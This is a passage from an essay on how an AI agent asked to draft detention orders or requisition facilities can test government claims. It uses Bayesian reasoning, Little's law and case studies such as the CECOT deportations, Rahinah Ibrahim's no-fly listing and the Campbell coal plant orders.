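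The scores also did not account for how common each sign was among people outside the gang. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the Venezuelans whom officers examined were members, and that 40% of members and 20% of everyone else had a crown, star or clock tattoo. The tattoo's likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise the chance of membership from 2% to about 4%. The agencies had some evidence of this problem. *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025), filed in court, includes a 2023 notice in which a Border Patrol intelligence unit listed tattoos of trains and of stars on the shoulders as possible signs of membership. The unit added that clocks, roses and Chicago Bulls clothing were typical of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign.

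No evidence could lower a score, because the form had no line for signs that someone was not a member. A supervisor had to approve each decision and could require an interview. Under the memo, the person had no right to a hearing or to judicial review.

### The men sent to CECOT

On 15 March 2025 the government flew 238 Venezuelans to CECOT, a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. It removed about 137 of them under the Act and the rest under ordinary immigration law. Officials called the men "monsters" and "the worst of the worst".

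DHS's own data showed that the vast majority of the men deported to El Salvador had no criminal convictions in the United States, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. At least 197 had none, and only six had convictions for violent offences, according to ProPublica's *The men Trump deported to a Salvadoran prison* (2025). The reporters also searched South American records and found that only a few of the men had committed violent crimes abroad, The Texas Tribune reported. The two newsrooms investigated together, so an AI that found these articles should count them as one source. It is a strong source because the data came from the department whose claims it undermined.

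Aspen Public Radio (2025) reported that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the selection by saying that DHS used "a litany of criteria". Robert Cerna, an ICE official, swore in March 2025 that officers had vetted each man carefully and had not relied on tattoos alone. Cerna's statement is hard to reconcile with the case of Andry Hernández Romero, an asylum seeker. Caracas Chronicles' *How Air Jordan Can Land You In a Salvadoran Prison* (2025) reported that the only evidence against him was a crown tattoo on each wrist, with "mom" and "dad" written underneath.

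Cerna also explained that many of the men had no US criminal record because they had been in the country only a short time. This is a fair point, and a gang member may never have been caught. But he then argued that the lack of information about each man highlighted the risk that man posed. This is a mistake, because if finding a criminal record makes membership more likely, finding none must make it less likely, if only slightly.

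### Eighteen months of litigation

While two of the planes were in the air, federal judge James Boasberg ordered the government to bring the men back. The government took them to CECOT anyway, and denies that it violated his order. In April 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the order because the men had sued in the wrong place, but all nine justices agreed that people facing removal under the Act must get notice and a chance to challenge it. In June, Boasberg wrote that there was significant evidence that many of the men had no connection to the gang. El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in July in a prisoner exchange.

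That December, Boasberg ruled that the government had denied the 137 men due process. His *Order* (2025) gave it until 5 January 2026 to propose either a way for them to return or another way to give them hearings. In February he ordered the government to arrange and pay for some of them to return. It appealed, arguing that he lacked jurisdiction and was interfering in foreign affairs. At a hearing on 25 September, two of the three appeals judges seemed to doubt that the men had a right to return, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026).

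Four days later, the full appeals court considered whether Boasberg could keep investigating who had defied his order. In April, a smaller panel had told him to stop, but many of the full court's judges seemed sceptical of the government, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). Ansari and Meraji (2026), writing for the civil liberties group that represents the men, complain in *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?* that the government's declarations still don't make clear who was responsible.

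In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed a separate challenge to the use of the Alien Enemies Act without resolving it, because the government had already deported the three plaintiffs, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reported that the government deported them without invoking the Act.

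These rulings were about procedure and jurisdiction, and none decided which of the men belonged to the gang. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts were still deciding whether the men could have hearings. An AI that prepares a removal order should not assume a court will correct a mistake in time.

### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. He wanted her on several watchlists, including one that leads to extra screening at airports, but not on the no-fly list. The form asked him to tick the lists she should *not* be on. He mistakenly ticked the lists he wanted her on, which put her on the no-fly list. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014).

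On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then took her off the no-fly list and let her fly the next day, but they left her on other lists.

The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa at the end of that month. Hers was one of a stack of cases that an official there said in an email contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn why the FBI was investigating each person, the official would have had to phone each agent, and had no time for that. The department therefore accepted the existence of an investigation as sufficient. As a result, two agencies appeared to have concerns about Ibrahim, although the State Department was relying on the FBI.

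In 2006 the government decided that she did not meet its standard of reasonable suspicion and removed her from the central database. It put her back in March 2007, removed her in May and put her back in October 2009, this time under a secret exception to the standard. When she applied for a visa to attend her court case, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

Ibrahim had sued in January 2006. The government argued that the court had no jurisdiction, that she had no standing to sue and that the evidence was a state secret. The case went to the appeals court twice. Kelley learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it. The government conceded at the trial that December that Ibrahim was not a threat and never had been. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct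 the error in every watchlist and database.

The judge didn't find that the wrong ticks caused all her later troubles. Kelley had meant to put her on some lists, and the reasons for the later entries are still secret. But someone could have found the mistake in minutes by showing Kelley the form and asking whether he had meant to ban her from flying. The unit that reviews travellers' complaints normally works only from existing records, so it was unlikely to do this.

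### Four databases and one entry

By the end of 2005 Ibrahim was in the central database, on the State Department's list, and on the lists that the United States exports to Canada and Australia. The central database feeds the others, but an AI that searched all four might wrongly conclude that several agencies in three countries had independently judged her to be dangerous.

Suppose a genuine listing has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the AI starts from a chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone is a terrorist. One listing raises this to 0.1%. If the AI multiplies by 10 for each of four listings copied from the same entry, it gets about 50%, which is 500 times too high. The AI should trace each entry to whoever first made it, as it would with circular reporting in the press. Databases often record when an entry arrived and from which system. The AI can then ask the person who made the first entry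 what they knew and what they meant to record.

A correction may also fail to reach every copy of a claim. If the office's database lists R.M. as a Brigade member but the court that examined the claim rejected it, the agent should believe the court's record, however many copies of the claim exist.

### Why an accurate test is usually wrong about attackers

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 will commit an attack, and that a test flags 99% of future attackers (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). In a city of a million people, there are 100 future attackers, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 people flagged, only about 1% are future attackers.

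The test is informative, because a positive result raises the estimated probability of an attack about 100-fold. But attackers are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct alarms. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test would have to clear about 99.99% of harmless people.

Real predictions are much worse than this. In a 2012 BMJ review, Fazel, Singh and colleagues found that tools designed to predict violent offending flagged 92% of the people who went on to be violent, but also 64% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

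Specific evidence can change the figure much more if it is common among attackers and very rare among everyone else. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A chance of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The agent multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

| Evidence about R.M. | Attackers with this evidence | Others with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
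|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was "angry enough to do something" | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.05% |
| Bought the chemicals and has no known use for them | 30% | 0.3% | 100 | 1% |
| Bought the chemicals and runs a swimming pool | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Named a target and a date in a recording | 20% | 0.001% | 20,000 | 67% |

The third row compares attackers who run pools with other people who run pools. Both groups buy the chemicals, so the purchase doesn't help distinguish them, although it looked like strong evidence in the row above. The recording is much more informative, because few harmless people discuss a target and a date. If R.M. had no pool and the agent had both the recording and the purchase, the odds would be about 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%, assuming the two were independent. The 0.001% has to cover jokes, film scripts and faked recordings, so the agent needs to check the recording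 before using such a low number.

The agent shouldn't really start from 1 in 10,000, since the office picked R.M. out for some reason. In the earlier example, 5% of the people the office accused of planning attacks really were planning one. But if the office named R.M. because of the chemicals, the 5% already accounts for them, and multiplying by 100 again would count them twice.

### Evidence that the person can't see

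Governments often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. A single detail may let a gang identify and kill an informant, and a suspect who learns about a hidden microphone will stop talking near it. Speed matters too. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told US officials he feared his son had become an extremist. A father has little reason to invent such a thing, but officials did not put the son on the no-fly list. On Christmas Day the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit.

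In 1997 the United Kingdom created special advocates to try to reconcile secrecy with a fair hearing. They are security-cleared barristers who read the secret evidence and represent the person's interests in closed hearings. They can question the government's witnesses and argue that some of the evidence doesn't need to be secret. In 2006 a special advocate who happened to work on two men's cases noticed that the government's secret accounts of a false passport contradicted each other. Neither man could have discovered this, and a judge who saw only one of the files would have missed it.

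After reading the secret evidence, a special advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. This is a serious limitation, because the person often knows the innocent explanation. An advocate for R.M. could read that R.M. had bought chemicals, but couldn't ask why. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he had to follow a European ruling, which he thought was wrong and might destroy the control order system. His worry was reasonable, since a government may drop an order against a dangerous suspect rather than expose an informant.

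The European Union's highest court dealt with a similar problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a UN committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets without giving him the evidence. In 2008 the court annulled the freeze, as it applied to him, because the EU had given him no chance to defend himself. The EU then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again.

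In its second judgment, in 2013, the court held that judges must check whether the reasons for a freeze are true, not only whether they would justify it if true. The authority has to substantiate at least one reason that is sufficient by itself, and the person doesn't have to prove the reasons false. If the authority refuses to show judges its evidence, they decide on what it has disclosed. One allegation was that a Bosnian bank Kadi partly owned might have been used to plan an attack. Kadi denied this in detail and the EU produced no evidence for it, so the court did not accept it. None of the other allegations justified the freeze either. The UN had removed him from its list in 2012, 11 years after adding him.

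### What the agent can borrow

The agent can ask a second AI, or preferably a person with clearance, to read the file on R.M.'s behalf and find the strongest innocent explanation for each piece of evidence. That explanation largely determines how often harmless people would produce the same evidence. "R.M. may have bought the chemicals by accident" is easy to dismiss, but "R.M. runs a swimming pool" explains the purchase, the quantity and the choice of seller, and the agent can check it in a business register.

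The second AI's agreement that R.M. is dangerous adds little, but its objections are useful if the agent can check them. The agent should also ask the office for contrary material, such as reports in which the informant described R.M. as harmless, and records of searches that found no weapons. The Carter Page applications went wrong partly because the FBI left such material out.

Secrecy doesn't have to prevent R.M. from answering. Once R.M. is in custody, an officer can ask about the chemicals without mentioning the informant. In a real emergency, the officer can do this within an hour of the arrest. Checking the business register first takes a few minutes and may make the arrest unnecessary.

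The agent can take from the Kadi judgments the rule that the office must substantiate a reason that is sufficient by itself. Brigade membership isn't sufficient for this detention order, because the law in our example requires grounds to believe that R.M. is preparing an attack. If the office's only evidence is the chemicals, an angry remark and a database entry, the agent should decline to draft the order and explain which claim lacks support. It could also offer to draft an application for a judge to approve surveillance of R.M., which might produce the specific evidence the office lacks.

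## When the claim is that a facility is needed

The security office also wants to take over a sports hall to hold 3,000 detainees. A claim that a facility is needed rests on a calculation, even if the office hasn't shown it, and the agent can ask for the inputs. How many people do the police expect to detain each day, and for how long? How many places do they already have, and how many of those are free and usable? How long will the extra demand last?

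Suppose the office replies that the police are detaining about 60 protesters a day and holding them for five days on average.

### Sixty arrests a day

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, states that the average number of people in a place equals the average number who arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay. Each detainee here needs a bed for five nights, so 60 new detainees a day need 60 × 5 = 300 beds. The result would be the same if some stayed one night and others ten, as long as the average was five. The law applies only after the flow has had time to settle, and on the first night the hall would hold only 60 people.

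The office has therefore asked for ten times the space that its own figures justify. To fill the hall with 60 arrests a day, it would have to hold people for 50 days on average, but the detention order it wants for R.M. lasts 14 days. To fill it with five-day stays, the police would have to arrest 600 people a day. They could also fill it in one night by arresting everyone in the central square, where live video showed about 3,000 people. The office hasn't mentioned any of these plans, and the agent should ask about all three.

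The figure may also be an honest mistake. At 60 arrests a day, the police would make 3,000 in 50 days, and someone in the office may have confused that total with the number in custody at one time. The US government made a similar mistake when it counted successive rotations of officers in Portland as 115 officers.

A fair test has to allow for busy days. If arrests were independent of one another, the number in custody would vary around 300 with a standard deviation of about 17 (the square root of 300), and 350 places would nearly always be enough. But police arrest protesters in groups, so the agent should allow a much larger margin above 300.

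| Scenario | Arrests a day | Average stay | Places needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own figures | 60 | 5 days | 300 |
| Everyone stays as long as R.M. would | 60 | 14 days | 840 |
| Arrests triple | 180 | 5 days | 900 |
| Both | 180 | 14 days | 2,520 |
| Hall full because of long stays | 60 | 50 days | 3,000 |
| Hall full because of mass arrests | 600 | 5 days | 3,000 |

Only the fourth scenario comes close to 3,000 without a tenfold change, and to rely on it the office would have to explain why someone who blocked a road should be held as long as a suspected bomber. The agent then subtracts the beds that are already free. If the prison service has 400 free beds an hour's drive away, even tripled arrests would require only 500 more.

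### A coal plant that was about to close

The US government made a much larger claim of need on 23 May 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep it available, eight days before it was due to retire. The Federal Power Act allows such orders in an emergency, and Wright declared that parts of the Midwest had a shortage of electricity and power plants. Several states and environmental groups objected, and the Department of Energy replied to them in *Order No. 202-25-3B* (2025).

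The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in that region, had already calculated how much generating capacity the region needed. It does this each year and holds an auction to secure that capacity. According to the American Public Power Association, MISO announced in April 2025 that there was "sufficient capacity throughout the MISO footprint". The table shows the results in gigawatts (GW), from MISO's *2025 PRA Results & Summer Readiness* (2025) and *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026).

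| Season | Capacity required | Capacity offered | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 135.2 | 137.8 | 2.6 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 124.6 | 134.3 | 9.6 |
| Summer 2026 | 137.9 | 142.6 | 4.6 |
| Winter 2026–27 | 127.5 | 134.7 | 7.3 |

The requirement already allows for bad weather and plant breakdowns. According to *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025), filed by the consumer group Public Citizen and other challengers, MISO runs thousands of simulations based on 30 years of weather and aims for supply to fall short no more than once in ten years. It also counts each plant at less than its full output to allow for breakdowns. For summer 2025, MISO expected demand to peak at 123 GW, or 130 GW if every utility's demand peaked at the same time. It had secured 137.6 GW, and had already assumed in its forecasts that Campbell would close.

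The department had some evidence for its claim. The summer surplus had fallen from about 6.5 GW in 2023 to 4.6 GW in 2024 and 2.6 GW in 2025, and MISO concluded that the region needed more capacity. One of its executives had told Congress in March 2025 that coal and gas plants might retire faster than suitable replacements could open. This evidence is a good reason to build power plants over the next few years, but it doesn't show that the region was short of power that summer.

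### When the worst case becomes the forecast

The department relied heavily on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC had put MISO at "elevated risk" for the summer, which is not its highest category. The rating meant that reserves could fall short if demand on the peak day was extreme, or if it was normal for a peak day but fewer plants than usual were running. Both scenarios require abnormal conditions, but the department wrote in its reply to the challengers that the rating suggested significant strain "even in normal operating conditions".

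A 2024 survey by MISO and state regulators gave a range for summer 2025 from a shortfall of 2.7 GW to a surplus of 1.1 GW, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Anyone who quoted only the lower figure would have predicted a serious shortage, but the auction showed a surplus of 2.6 GW, above the range. The next survey predicted a surplus of 1.4 to 6.1 GW for summer 2026, and the result, 4.6 GW, was within that range.

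An AI could have found problems within minutes in two other pieces of evidence the department cited. One was a forecast that much of the Midwest had a 33% to 40% chance of an unusually warm summer. The US weather agency divides past summers into three equal groups (cool, average and warm), so a forecaster with no information would give a warm one a 33% chance. The order also listed the Big Rock Point nuclear plant as an example of recent closures in Michigan, although it shut down in 1997.

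### Did the grid need Campbell?

The department argued that the summer had proved it right, because MISO issued alerts for its central region on at least 40 of the 69 days from 11 June to 18 August. But these included alerts for hot and severe weather, and MISO's procedures allow weather alerts during normal operations. The department described one energy emergency alert, on 23 June, which was at the lowest of three levels.

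*Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) reported that environmental groups replied that there was no evidence the Campbell plant had ever been needed to avoid an emergency. The lack of blackouts doesn't settle this either way, because the plant stayed available. A better test is to find the hour when the grid had the least power to spare and compare that spare power with Campbell's output. If Campbell was generating 1 GW and other plants could have supplied another 2 GW where it was needed, the grid could have managed without Campbell.

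The department's best evidence came the following winter. According to *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running* (Plumer, 2026), a spokesman said the emergency orders had helped prevent blackouts during a storm. MISO's 2026 update doesn't mention Campbell, but in it MISO said that emergency power from a neighbouring grid was "key to addressing capacity concerns" during Winter Storm Fern. The region needed this help despite a planned winter surplus of 9.6 GW, partly because some of its reserves were stranded in the south, so a planned surplus doesn't prove that power will be available where people need it.

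Still, a storm that lasts a few days supports an order that lasts a few days, and Plumer reported that earlier administrations had used this power that way. Wright's orders run for 90 days, and he has kept renewing them while the reasons changed. The first was based on summer demand. By the fourth, in February 2026, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-16* described the problem as year-round. The Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* complained that the fifth order largely copied the previous four.

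It also matters whether the facility can meet the need, because an old plant may break down on the day it was kept open for. The challengers' engineer found that Campbell's three units were between 45 and 63 years old when the orders began, and that all had broken down for long periods in the previous two years.

By summer 2026 the case for an emergency had weakened. The Sierra Club (2026), one of the challengers, argued that the region had gained capacity even without Campbell. MISO's figures support this. If its 2026 total included all of Campbell's 1.56 GW, the surplus without the plant would still be about 3.1 GW, more than in 2025.

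### Seven orders and one ruling

At a hearing in May 2026 the government argued that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed. According to Inside Climate News' *What Is an Energy Emergency?*, the government also relied partly on a report the department had written after the orders began. The report may be accurate, but it can't be what convinced Wright in May 2025, and it isn't an independent source.

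On 11 September a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the department's emergency order. The court held that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the federal government should step in only when states and grid operators can't or won't act.

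Wright disagreed and issued a seventh order on 13 November. It runs until 12 February 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026). The department also asked the full court to rehear the case. By 8 December the court had rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to Howland's *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (2026).

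The ruling was about what legally counts as an emergency, so an AI should rely on MISO's figures to assess how much power the region had.

### The tents in the Everglades

In summer 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, used state emergency powers to take over a county-owned airfield in the Everglades and build an immigration detention centre, which officials named "Alligator Alcatraz". Workers put up the tents and trailers in days, and the centre opened in July. Officials planned for about 3,000 detainees at first and spoke of up to 5,000. DeSantis later said the state had acted "because there was a gap" (Collins, 2026, *Florida's 'Alligator Alcatraz' immigration detention center has closed, governor says*).

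Nationally, ICE held about 57,000 people in mid-July 2025, about 15,500 more than the 41,500 beds Congress had funded. But a funded bed isn't the same as a physical one, and ICE was evidently holding the extra people somewhere. The national total also doesn't show how many places Florida lacked.

The site seems to have been much larger than its early use required. It held almost 1,000 people at its busiest that summer, about a third of the number initially planned. In late August a judge ordered the state to wind it down, and officials moved most of the detainees elsewhere within days. In September an appeals court let the site stay open. The quick transfers show that other facilities could take several hundred people at short notice, but not that they could have taken 3,000.

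DeSantis said that 21,000 people were deported through the site before it closed in June 2026. It operated for about 350 days, which gives a rate of 60 people a day, the same as in the invented request. By Little's law, an average of 1,000 detainees would mean an average stay of about 17 days, and a full site of 3,000 would mean 50 days. The real arrival rate was probably higher, because the governor's figure leaves out people who were released or transferred without being deported. If so, the stays would have been shorter. Daily headcounts would show how much of the site was in use, and an AI asked to approve its expansion should have requested them.

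The closure gives some support to DeSantis's account. He had described the site as temporary, and federal officials said they no longer needed it because they had more permanent facilities, Collins reported. Officials had moved the last detainees out earlier in June because of hurricane season. But the site had also opened during hurricane season, so the weather alone doesn't explain why they accepted the risk in 2025 and not in 2026. They probably changed course because they had more space elsewhere by then.

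### Shortages that come from a choice

Claims like these are easier to test than claims about what R.M. intends. Arrests, beds and megawatts are recorded, often by several organisations, and the numbers have to be consistent. If the office exaggerates the length of stay to justify the hall, it has to defend a stay that long to the courts. A forecast about this summer can also be checked by autumn, whereas the absence of an attack proves little about whether someone planned one.

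But accurate numbers can still mislead, because officials can create a shortage by deciding not to use what they have. Florida had closed Baker Correctional Institution in 2021 because it lacked staff. In August 2025, weeks after opening the tents, DeSantis announced that the prison would become a second detention centre with about 1,300 beds. In July those beds would have counted as unavailable, although the state could make them usable. The security office might likewise leave out a prison wing that it closed to save money. The agent should ask why each unavailable place is unavailable and how long it would take to open. If it would take six months, the shortage is real for now.

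The requester's own policy can also create the demand. In May 2025 the White House announced a goal of at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. If ICE held each person for 30 days on average, it would need 90,000 beds, more than twice the number Congress had funded. The need for beds would be real, and an elected government can decide to make more arrests. But the need depends on the policy, and the agent should say so rather than call it an emergency the government must respond to.

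A measure can prolong the shortage that justifies it. At the May hearing, a lawyer named Chagnon told Judge Pillard that keeping Campbell open "crowds out other investment", because companies can't plan around a plant that may or may not be running, Utility Dive reported. This is plausible, but it doesn't seem to have stopped much investment so far, since companies offered 5.6 GW of new capacity in MISO's 2026 summer auction.

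For the sports hall, the agent could send the office these questions.

| Question | Who else might know | What should prompt a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did you detain on each of the last 14 days? | Courts, defence lawyers | A worst case with no probability attached |
| How long did you hold them? | Courts, released detainees | A stay longer than the law allows |
| How many places exist, and where? | Prison service | A count of only the nearest cells |
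| How many are free, and why are the others not usable? | Prison staff, inspectors | Places closed to save money |
| What would reduce the demand? | Prosecutors, judges | Arrests for offences that usually lead to a fine |
| When will you give the hall back? | The hall's owner | Repeated renewals for different reasons |

If the answers match the figures of 60 arrests and five days, and the prison service has 400 free beds, the office doesn't need the hall yet. The agent could instead draft a request for those beds, along with a plan to take over a 500-place building for two weeks if arrests triple.

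## How far to believe a claim, and when fabrication cannot be detected

The request for the hall depended on numbers that several organisations record. For the square and for R.M., the agent is more likely to have a mix of good and doubtful evidence, and it has to decide how much belief that evidence justifies.

### Combining the evidence about the square

When the agent multiplied the odds of an attack by R.M. by a likelihood ratio, it was using Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for updating a belief:

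odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are illustrative. One protest in ten turns violent, so the odds of violence are 1 to 9 when the office's letter arrives. The office claims violence at 95% of violent protests, but also at 60% of peaceful ones. Its letter therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, and raises the chance of violence only from 10% to about 15%. If the office made the claim at just 5% of peaceful protests, the ratio would be 19, and the same letter would raise the chance to about 68%.

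Next, the agent gets the log of the city police, who don't answer to the office.

| Evidence | Chance of it if violent | Chance of it if peaceful | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| The office's letter | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| The city police log | 80% | 10% | 8 | 58% |
| A second report copied from the log | | | 1 | 58% |

A copy of a report adds no evidence, because it isn't an independent source. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives this rule formally, and also covers fresh reports from a source whose reliability is uncertain. Suppose a police officer is either careful and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and both are equally likely. The officer's first report of violence multiplies the odds that it occurred by about 2.3. A second report multiplies them by only about 1.7, because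 both may be guesses.

### Why a free statement carries so little

The office's letter is weak evidence because the office could write it just as easily if its claims were false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed sender can convey through such a message to a receiver who has to act.

In a simple version of their model, the severity of a protest is a number from 0 to 1, all values are equally likely, and only the office knows the true one. The agent wants its response to match the severity, while the office always wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the agent believed exact figures, the office would inflate them, so the agent can't rely on them. But the office can still credibly send one of two words. It writes "calm" for anything below 0.3 and "violent" for anything above, and the agent responds with the average of the range,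 which is 0.15 for "calm" and 0.65 for "violent". At exactly 0.3, the office wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it prefers "calm" below 0.3 and "violent" above it, and has no reason to lie. If the office wanted a response at least 0.25 stronger than the agent did, the agent would learn nothing from the letter.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. A sender who wants the same thing as the receiver can reveal everything, and one with directly opposed interests can't usefully convey anything. The agent has the further problem of not knowing how far the office's interests differ from its own.

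Audits can restore some of the lost information. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied deals in which one side can learn the truth only by paying for a check. The model helps explain ordinary debt, in which the lender can pay for an inspection only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The agent can likewise accept a report of a quiet evening and check only the claims that would trigger a measure.

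If an office sends more requests than the agent can check, the agent can audit a random sample. Suppose the office gains 10 units from a successful lie and loses 40 if the lie is exposed, perhaps because a judge would then have to approve all its requests for a year. Lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 20%. If an audit always exposes a lie, auditing a little over one request in five is enough. If an audit exposes only 30% of the office's forgeries, the agent has to audit two thirds of requests. If an audit exposes fewer than 20%, even auditing every request won't deter the office.

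If an audit programme cut the office's false claims from 60% of peaceful protests to 5%, the probability that the claim in its letter is true would rise from 15% to 68%. Random audits suit minor measures, such as closing a road for an hour, but every request for a detention should be checked.

### Using a requester's record

To use any of this, the agent needs to know how often the office has been wrong. If someone later checked ten of its claims and eight were true, a common rule of thumb adds one true claim and one false claim to the record and estimates 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. After three correct claims out of three, the same rule gives 80%, which leaves a sensible amount of doubt for such a short record. This percentage already accounts for the office having made the claim, so the agent shouldn't also multiply by the letter's ratio. The estimate assumes that the new claim resembles the checked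 ones, but a dishonest office can be truthful about small things for a year and then lie about R.M.

Real records are messier. In early 2026 the US Justice Department corrected several of its own court filings and statements. *Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges’ Patience* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in January the department gave a Maryland judge new information about how much access the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, had gained to Americans' personal data. In March it told a Rhode Island court that a hearing had included inaccurate statements about its demands for voter records, and it withdrew parts of its briefs on courthouse arrests. Philip Pro, a retired federal judge, said that substantive corrections were rare in his decades on the bench.

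The courthouse mistake seems to have appeared in lawsuits in Washington and California as well as New York, according to IBTimes UK's *DOJ Admits to Federal Judge It Misrepresented ICE Authority*, so counting by lawsuit would record one mistake three times. It is also unclear whose record the mistake should count against. ICE sent its own staff a "reminder" on 19 March that the guidance didn't cover immigration courts, five days before the department's lawyers learned of it. The agent should use the record of whoever is closest to the fact. For the attack plan, that means the informant's record first, then the handler's, then the office's.

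Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted cases in which courts distrusted the government's information. The running total was over 35 in mid-September 2025 and over 60 by 20 November, and Just Security had identified 90 by March 2026. These cases are a good reason to ask for evidence, but the total can't give an error rate, because it never falls, a judge's distrust doesn't prove that a statement was false, and nobody has counted the accurate statements.

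The presumption in the title is the courts' habit of assuming that officials did their jobs properly and in good faith. A lawyer who spent 33 years at the Justice Department defended it in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (2025), on the grounds that requiring a challenger to offer some evidence of a problem first keeps courts from getting "tied up in a lot of minutiae". The agent could reasonably adopt the same default for routine matters, such as whether a file is complete. It would work poorly for the detention order, because R.M. doesn't know about the request and so can't offer evidence.

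Corrections also deserve some credit, since the worst offenders may never make any. If the agent trusted the office less after each one, the office would learn to keep quiet about its mistakes. A former department attorney told Bloomberg Government that judges had been trying to hold the administration accountable without discouraging lawyers from reporting problems.

A record of sources' reliability helps only if it is accurate. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested ways for an agent to handle conflicting statements. Bayesian updating scored 100 when the reliability ratings matched the sources' true reliability. When every source had the same rating, it scored 67, lower than the 74 for believing the latest statement.

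### What a detector's verdict is worth

The calculation for the square treated the police log as genuine. The agent might use a detector to check the photograph. The table shows the results for 1,000 exhibits with a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of genuine exhibits, which is far better than the detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested. It covers one case where forgeries are rare and careless, and another where they are common and the forgers have adapted, so the detector catches only 30% of them.

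| | 2% fabricated, 90% caught | 20% fabricated, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 18 of 20 | 60 of 200 |
| Genuine exhibits flagged | 49 of 980 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance that a flagged exhibit is fabricated | 27% | 60% |
| Chance that a passed exhibit is fabricated | 0.2% | 16% |

In the first case, nearly three quarters of the flagged exhibits are genuine, so a flag justifies only asking for the original file. In the second, a pass lowers the chance of fabrication only from 20% to 16%, though the maker could still truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate on last year's forgeries. If forgers tested every picture first and sent only those that passed, the chance that a passed exhibit was fabricated would be about 21%, slightly higher than with no detector.

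The possibility of an undetected forgery also limits how strong any other evidence can be. In the earlier example, a recording in which someone names a target and a date had a likelihood ratio of 20,000, because 20% of attackers and only 0.001% of other people would produce one. Given the office's 5% record on attack plans, such a recording would make R.M.'s attack almost certain. But if the office forges a convincing recording of 2% of the harmless people it accuses, the ratio falls to 10 and the chance of an attack is about 34%. The agent can't raise that chance much by listening to the recording more carefully.

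### A consistent file is cheap to write

Contradictions used to expose many forgeries, including the letters from Niger. If 80% of genuine files are free of contradictions and only 20% of forged ones are, consistency has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the file being genuine. But a forger can now have a language model write the file and check it for errors. If 99% of forged files become consistent, the ratio falls to 0.8, and consistency becomes weak evidence of forgery.

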